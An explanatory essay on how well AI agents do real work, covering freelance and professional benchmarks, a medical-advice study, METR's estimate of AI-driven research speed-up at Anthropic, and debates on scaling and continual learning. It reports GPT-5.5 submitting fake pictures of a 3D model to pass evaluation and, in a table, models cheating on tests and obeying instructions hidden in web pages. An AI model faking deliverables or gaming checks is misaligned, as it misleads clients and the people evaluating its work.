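Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, tested whether AI agents could complete whole freelance projects. The researchers, mostly from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, hired 358 freelancers through Upwork and bought examples of their past work. After adding some projects from elsewhere and removing unsuitable ones, they had 240 projects covering 23 types of work, including architecture, product design, video, audio and data analysis.

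Each project has a written brief, the files needed to do the work, and the version that a professional produced. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The AI agent gets the brief and the files. Three human evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. This overall judgement is the main difference from a benchmark that a program scores. The researchers had tried detailed scoring guides, but found that work could meet every listed requirement and still be unprofessional.

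The best agent in October 2025, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects, which is six out of 240. Those six were worth $1,720 of the $143,991 total, so they were cheaper than average. Evaluators' written comments on the AI agents' work mentioned these faults, sometimes several in the same project:

| Fault | Share of AI work affected |
|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% |
| Incomplete | 35.7% |
| Corrupted or unusable files | 17.6% |
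| Inconsistencies | 14.8% |

The agents often could not check their own work, particularly when that required looking at a 3D model or playing a game. Some of the work they delivered had faults a person would notice immediately. One agent made an eight-second video instead of an eight-minute one, and in another case a house looked different in each picture. The agents did better at audio editing, logos, written reports and interactive charts.

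Scores have risen quickly since then. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the July results, and Anthropic published the November results when it introduced Claude Fable 5.2.

| Date | Agent's model | Projects completed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus (an agent product) | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
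| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | about 21% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | about 21% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Better models were only part of the reason for the rise. By July the agents had a second AI that acted as a demanding client, opened the finished files, compared them with the brief and sent the work back for corrections. Fable 5 also had a spending limit of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models, partly because it costs more to run. A human charged $200 for the median project.

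The Remote Labor Index is still easier than freelancing in some ways. It leaves out projects that require talking to the client or working in a team, and the researchers made sure every brief contained enough information. It is harder in another way, because a real client might ask for changes instead of rejecting the first version.

### Why GDPval gives a different picture

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that OpenAI published at almost the same time, seems to contradict the 2.5%. Experienced professionals in 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own work, and other professionals compared the AI's result with a human's without knowing which was which. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model tested, did at least as well as the human on almost half of the tasks.

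Each GDPval task is to produce a particular piece of work, such as a legal brief or a spreadsheet, from full instructions and any files needed. Much of the work is writing and analysis, which language models do well. The Remote Labor Index has longer projects and much more design, audio and video, where one missing part can make the whole product useless. GDPval is therefore a reasonable guide to how often a model can help with part of a job, and the Remote Labor Index is a reasonable guide to how often it can take over a whole project.

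GPT-5 also did worse on GDPval when OpenAI gave it shorter instructions that left out some of the context. At work, someone has to supply that context, and may not realise that the model needs it.

Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to find the relevant background themselves, and Epoch AI judged the results by the standard it expects of employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the scoring guide's requirements on average, which does not mean that 65% of their work was ready to use. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested those two newer models and four others, and none met the employee standard. These results come from one small organisation, but unlike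 the programming trials, they cover some of the strongest models of late 2026.

### Medical advice

A model can also fail to help the person who asks, even when it can produce the right answer. Bean, Payne, Parsons and colleagues tested this in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), a randomised study of 1,298 people in the United Kingdom. Each participant read a doctor-written description of a medical problem, then named conditions that might explain it and chose what to do, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers gave some participants GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and told a control group to use whatever they normally would, which was usually a search engine.

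The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when the researchers gave them the descriptions directly. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group. They chose the right course of action in less than 44.2% of cases, compared with 56.3% for the models alone.

Many participants left out important symptoms, so the models worked from incomplete descriptions. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds of conversations, about twice as often as participants included one in their final answers. The models typically suggested two or more conditions, many of them wrong, and participants had no good way to choose between them.

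When people left out symptoms, the models rarely made up for it, whereas a doctor would have asked about them. Small differences in wording could also change the models' advice. Two participants described similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care.

The researchers also replaced the participants with another language model that played the patient. These simulated patients did better than the human participants, so a company that tests its medical chatbot this way could overestimate how much it helps people. But the human participants were not ill, and might have described symptoms they actually had more carefully. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking questions.

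AI has done better in clinics where the users were trained and did not have to write prompts. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Kenya. An AI tool read the clinician's notes during the visit and warned of possible mistakes. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer errors in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment than those without it, according to doctors who reviewed a sample of the records. The study found no significant difference in how patients were doing afterwards. OpenAI helped run the study, and the tool used an OpenAI model.

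### Research inside Anthropic

AI companies are among the heaviest users of their own models, including unreleased ones. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much this use has sped up Anthropic's research. Between August 12 and October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff reviewed the company's internal data and interviewed around 15 employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

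This study had no control group, so METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with its earlier progress, then looked for the cause of the difference. Anthropic's capability index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

Including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. It also suggests that Anthropic's models may instead be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are, in which case the higher figure could be more accurate.

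The result also depends on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could fit an explanation in which Anthropic made one jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise progressed at its usual pace. That explanation is much harder to defend when the internal models are included.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It is much less certain of its estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

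Anthropic said it removed most of the key evidence from METR's public report to keep confidential information from helping other AI developers. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions. METR says much of the removed evidence could be interpreted in several ways, so it may not settle the matter.

The study is also limited because its index consists of benchmark scores, which show how quickly models are improving at well-defined tasks rather than at research in general. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's warning that progress on messier work may not have sped up as much. METR also understood that AI could not yet, entirely on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

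METR's estimate is higher than the one Anthropic gave the public in August, which described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than double. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version of the same document. The gap is tiny compared with the uncertainty in either number, but the public statement made the acceleration sound further from a doubling than it was. In a separate review of that document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

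### How much of the research does Claude lead?

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic sorted about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July into categories. Claude examined how employees did each kind of work, and a separate Claude model rated AI's role on a scale from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (AI works entirely on its own). At AL4, AI does most of a task from a general instruction and a person only supervises. Claude did not reach AL5 in any of the work Anthropic measured.

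This figure describes who does the work, so it can't be converted directly into a speed-up. If the 26% that Claude leads took no time and everything else took as long as before, the whole job would go only 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). Doubling the speed would require AI to speed up much of the remaining work too. That is plausible, because AI at least collaborated in more than 90% of the work. But Claude both researched each task and produced the ratings, so any error it makes consistently would affect the result at every stage.

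A third, very different number comes from Anthropic, whose engineers merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated that the increase still implies that each researcher's output more than doubled. His calculation, which some of his colleagues disagree with, assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old.

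Asking employees is not a reliable alternative. In its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and people find such questions hard to answer accurately. The developers in METR's first trial had the same difficulty and got the direction of the effect wrong, even though they had just finished the tasks.

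### When is it worth asking the model first?

These studies cover very different jobs, but how much AI helps in each depends on how long people spend explaining the work and checking the result. Suppose a person could do a task in T minutes. They need c minutes to brief the model and check its answer, and the answer is usable with probability p. If it isn't, they do the task themselves. The expected time is

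c + (1 − p) × T

so trying the model first saves time only if p is greater than c/T. For a one-hour task and a model that succeeds 45% of the time, 20 minutes of briefing and checking gives an expected time of 53 minutes. With 30 minutes of briefing and checking, it is 63 minutes, and the person would have been faster without AI.

This helps explain the result of METR's first trial. The developers could work quickly because they knew the projects, and much of what they knew was not written down where the AI could read it. Explaining it took time, as did checking code against high standards. A newcomer might have gained from the same tool but would also have been worse at spotting its mistakes.

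Freelance projects are more promising by this measure. Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index needed 11.4 minutes on average to judge a piece of work, while the median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Even a low success rate could therefore save a lot of time. A real client would need longer than the evaluators, who had a professional's finished version for comparison. The client might also not know exactly what they want until they see a first attempt, so the brief may have to change.

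The formula assumes that people recognise a bad answer, but participants in the medical study often could not. Following wrong advice about a serious illness is far worse than losing the time spent asking. In those cases, the model needed to find out what the person had left out and make the right advice hard to miss. More medical knowledge would not have helped much, since the model already did well with the full descriptions.

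AI could do some of the checking, as it did for the freelance agents in July. But when the Center for AI Safety tried using AI instead of human evaluators, the AI rated GPT-5.5's success almost three times too high. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake pictures of a 3D model, and evaluators could discover this only by opening the 3D model itself.

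## Will more training compute close the gap?

More training compute will probably keep making models fail less often, but it is unlikely to close the gap by itself. Models still learn little from the work they do after release, and even a perfect answer may need a clinical trial or a manager's approval before anyone can act on it. AI researchers disagree about which of these problems limits models most.

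### The case for scale

Pachocki argues that modern AI techniques mostly make use of intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict text. Prediction is equivalent to compression, because a program that predicts a file well can store it in fewer bits. To predict the last line of a calculation, a model must be able to do the calculation. On this view, a lower loss should mean fewer mistakes in almost any kind of work.

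In *Why AI Progress Suddenly Feels Real*, a 2026 interview from The Transcript Desk, Yann Dubois, who co-leads a post-training team at OpenAI, says lower error rates make agents useful. An agent has some chance of making a mistake every couple of minutes, and OpenAI tries to reduce that chance. Dubois thinks that around December 2025 the company's models became reliable enough to do a significant part of its own work. Users experienced a sudden change, although the models had improved steadily.

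For example, suppose a task takes a person an hour, and briefing an agent and checking its work takes 20 minutes. Under the half-life model, an agent with a 30-minute half-life succeeds 25% of the time. Trying the agent first, and doing the task by hand if it fails, therefore takes 65 minutes on average, five minutes longer than not using the agent. If the half-life doubles to an hour, the agent succeeds half the time and the average falls to 50 minutes, which saves ten minutes.

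About two years earlier, Dubois had thought pretraining was reaching its limits. He changed his mind partly because Anthropic seemed to get very good results from models whose prices suggested they were larger. That is weak evidence, since outsiders have overestimated how much compute Anthropic's models took. He also says larger models usually need fewer reasoning tokens, because they do more computation per token.

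Dwarkesh Patel, who co-wrote the study of pretraining data with Han, describes the companies' bet on RL in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, from the Dwarkesh Podcast. A model that practises millions of checkable tasks in thousands of different settings may learn to handle long, open-ended work in general. It needs far more practice than a person, but the developer pays for that practice once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. If a model could keep six months of work in context, it might never need to update its parameters on the job.

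Progress in 2026 supports much of this. Almost every new generation of models has succeeded more often on METR tasks of a given length, and the best agents now complete many more of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects. But developers changed their methods as well as the amount of compute they used, and open models have improved even at a fixed pretraining loss. Ivanov infers from the open models' improvement that a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress, if closed models behave similarly.

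Loss is also an average, so it can fall because a model has become better at predicting code, even if the model is no better at noticing that a client forgot to mention something.

### Do models learn in the wrong way?

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist and a co-founder of the start-up Safe Superintelligence, thinks models lack something more basic. In November 2025 he told Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He gave the example of a coding model that apologises for a bug, introduces a second while fixing it, then brings back the first when the user complains again.

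He suspects that developers choose RL tasks that resemble benchmarks, which makes narrow learning look better than it is. He compares two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, and another who does very well after 100 hours. The second student will probably have the better career, but models are trained like the first.

Sutskever concludes that people have a better general method of learning than models do, because people learn algebra and programming from relatively few examples. He accepts that evolution gives people a head start in sight and movement, which our ancestors needed for millions of years, but our ancestors didn't need algebra or programming.

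This is a good argument that a better method exists. It doesn't show that current methods will fail, because a model can make up for inefficient learning with far more practice than any person could get. Sutskever also admits that neurons may do more computation than researchers think, which could make human-like learning harder to reproduce.

He expects a model with a hundred times the scale to be different, but not to transform everything. He later clarified that scaling will keep bringing improvements, but that "something important" will still be missing (The Decoder, 2025). He has not said publicly what that is, so it is hard to know what result would prove him wrong.

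In 2026, models proved mathematical results that they could not have memorised, which is evidence against the strongest version of his view. But proofs are easy to check, so mathematics is also where heavy practice should work best. Pretraining also improved sharply that year, though much of the improvement came from better methods.

In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) says Sutskever was "early" in declaring an era of research, because coding agents have since made research much easier. Lambert expects models to become superhuman at engineering large computing systems within a few years, but doubts that this will make them "dramatically different in nature".

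### The employee who never learns

Patel's main complaint is that models don't learn on the job. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), he describes a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher told her it would be easy to train a model to do this. Patel argues that a person can learn the task without anyone building a training programme. Most jobs include many small tasks like this, and they differ from one workplace to the next.

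More RL doesn't easily solve this, because some tasks are hard to practise even when the result is easy to check. A developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a software project, but Amazon would block a thousand agents trying to go through its checkout. Patel thinks this helps explain why models improved more slowly at using websites than at programming.

AI companies can build copies of popular websites, and AI may soon do this for them. But nobody can build an accurate copy of an election, a court case or a new business. The outcome may take years, and nobody can rerun the same events a thousand times to find out which decision mattered.

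In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

Patel still makes the complaint. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he says GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor. However, he now expects AI to find the missing learning method by automating AI research, where many results are quick to check.

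In December 2025, Patel called that route "super implausible" for models without a child's basic ability to learn. A reader replied that the models would only have to speed up ordinary research, so that 5 to 15 years of work took one to three. Patel now makes a very similar argument to the reader's.

If he is right, compute could close the gap indirectly, by letting researchers run the experiments that lead to a better method. Sutskever doubts that such experiments need the largest computers. He pointed out that researchers developed the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, on 8 to 64 GPUs. Patel replied that the transformer became standard only after it had worked at larger and larger scales, and Sutskever agreed.

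### Teaching a model after its release

*Continual learning* means updating a model's parameters from experience while it is in use. Most models instead rely on their *context*, the text currently available to them. They learn quickly from context, but storing it takes a lot of memory. By Patel's figures, Llama 3's 70-billion-parameter model uses 320 kilobytes for each token in its context. During training it stored only about 0.075 bits per token (70 billion parameters of 16 bits each, divided by 15 trillion tokens), about 35 million times less. A context of a million tokens would need 320 gigabytes, the combined memory of four H100 GPUs. Newer designs need less memory per token.

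Some products already learn from use. The code editor Cursor has a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and learns from more than 400 million requests a day. Those requests only teach it to suggest edits that people accept. In *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, a Chinese report on a discussion between Patel and three AI researchers, 张 describes a similar loop for Cursor's Composer model. Every five hours, Cursor tests the updated model and releases it only if it has improved. Neither system learns how a particular customer's company works.

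A method called *on-policy self-distillation* could help with that. After a long session, the developer uses two versions of the same model, a "teacher" that is given everything from the session and a "student" that isn't. The student attempts a task, and training moves its probability for each token towards the teacher's. For example, if the session included a company's unusual test command, the teacher might give that command a probability of 90% where the student gives it 5%. Training raises the student's probability, so the student becomes more likely to produce the command without the old session.

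This gives the student feedback on every token and doesn't require a pass-or-fail grade, but it works only if the teacher learned the right lessons. The feedback also becomes much less useful after the student's first serious mistake, because the rest of its attempt follows a path the teacher would not have taken.

Repeated updates also cause *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a model loses older abilities as it learns new ones. Patel expects self-distillation to leave unrelated knowledge mostly intact. But Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at Baseten, says in 张's report that on-policy distillation and ordinary training on examples both cause forgetting after hundreds of small updates. RL changes the parameters very little, so it causes less forgetting but also adds little new knowledge.

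Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, considers forgetting "totally curable". Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* reports that he and Khurram Javed have founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously. Another start-up, Engram, wants its models to be "always training". Its co-founder Jessy Lin argues in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* that the main obstacle to more useful models is now understanding new and changing situations, rather than raw intelligence. Sutton and Lin are founders describing what they hope to build, so O'Neill's account of what goes wrong in practice deserves more weight for now.

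Patel also suggests a more speculative method, in which a model builds a simulation of a user's work and practises there. EfficientZero, a game-playing model, did something similar. For every step in the real game, it played out dozens in its own simulation, and it could probably beat a human novice after each had played a new Atari game for two hours. A law firm is much harder to simulate than an Atari game, though, and Sutton and Javed object that the real world is far more complex than any simulator.

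### Limits outside the model

Better models may also have less effect than expected because the people and organisations around them change slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that human and organisational change will limit the pace of AI's effects more than its capabilities will, though they expect those capabilities to improve quickly.

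Kapoor and colleagues give medicine as one example. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a drug takes four years to discover and eight to test and approve. If AI makes discovery ten times as fast, the total falls from 12 years to 8.4. Even if discovery were instant, testing and approval would still take eight years. Kapoor and colleagues want researchers and regulators to look for faster ways to test drugs as well.

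In his December 2025 essay, Patel called slow adoption an excuse for abilities that models lack. He argued that skilled immigrants find work quickly, and that a model as capable as a person would be even easier to bring in because it could read a company's files in minutes. This is persuasive for office work that a manager could hand over immediately, but much less so for work that depends on patients, courts or regulators.

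Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on easily checked tasks and on open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected the research papers that leading agents produced. This shows a gap but does not show that it is growing. The best score on the Remote Labor Index, which also depends on human judgement, rose more than sixteenfold in about a year. Kapoor's group plans to repeat its tests with newer models, which would show the trend more directly.

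### Matching remedies to failures

"More scale" can mean very different remedies. More pretraining gives a model broader knowledge, while RL on realistic tasks changes how it uses that knowledge. Providing better memory, tools and independent checks leaves the model's parameters unchanged. The table gives a rough judgement of how much each remedy would help.

| Failure | More pretraining | More RL on realistic tasks | Better surroundings |
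|---|---|---|---|
| The model lacks public knowledge | helps a lot | helps little | search tools |
| It makes slips during long tasks | helps somewhat | teaches it to check and backtrack | automatic tests |
| Its code works but maintainers reject it | helps somewhat | helps if maintainers' standards set the score | written conventions, review |
| The user leaves out important facts | helps little | teaches it to ask questions | access to records |
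| It doesn't know how a workplace operates | helps little | helps little | notes, past work |
| It cheats on tests | helps little | depends on the scoring | checks it can't see or change |
| It obeys instructions hidden in a web page | helps little | helps if training includes attacks | limited permissions |
| Approval takes years | no help | no help | changes to the institution |

Continual learning would help most with knowledge of a particular workplace. It might also help with skills such as running a business, where each attempt is slow and impossible to repeat.

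The boundary between pretraining and RL is less clear than it looks in the table. Developers now often add a stage called *mid-training*, which gives extra weight to high-quality text and worked reasoning. Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra estimates in 张's report that mid-training takes a model 80% of the way to where it ends up after RL.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, says in the same report that RL also makes creative writing less varied, with models reusing the same themes and character names.

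### What would ten times today's compute show?

A model with ten times GPT-6 Astra's compute would take about 10^28 operations to train. The fairest test would keep its training methods and tools the same as Astra's. These predictions are inferences from each side's arguments:

| Test | If scale is enough | If models need a better way to learn | If organisations are the main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
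| Open-ended work, judged by experts | improves about as much as checkable work | improves much less | may improve a lot |
| Months of feedback in one job | few corrections needed from the start | the same mistakes keep returning | good work waits for other people |
| Companies that adopt the model but change nothing else | output rises quickly | output rises little because of errors | output rises little despite good work |
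| An older model in a reorganised company | small gain | small gain | large gain |

Patel's video editor would make a good test case. Suppose a new human editor needs 20 corrections on the first video and five by the tenth. If scale is enough, the larger model might need only five corrections from the start. If the model can't learn on the job, it might need 12 on the first video and still 12 on the fiftieth. If organisations are the main limit, the model's edits would be good but each video would still wait a week for approval.

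If a model improved from 12 corrections to two, that alone would not show that scale was enough. Its developer might have added a new learning method, perhaps one that AI researchers invented, as Patel now expects.
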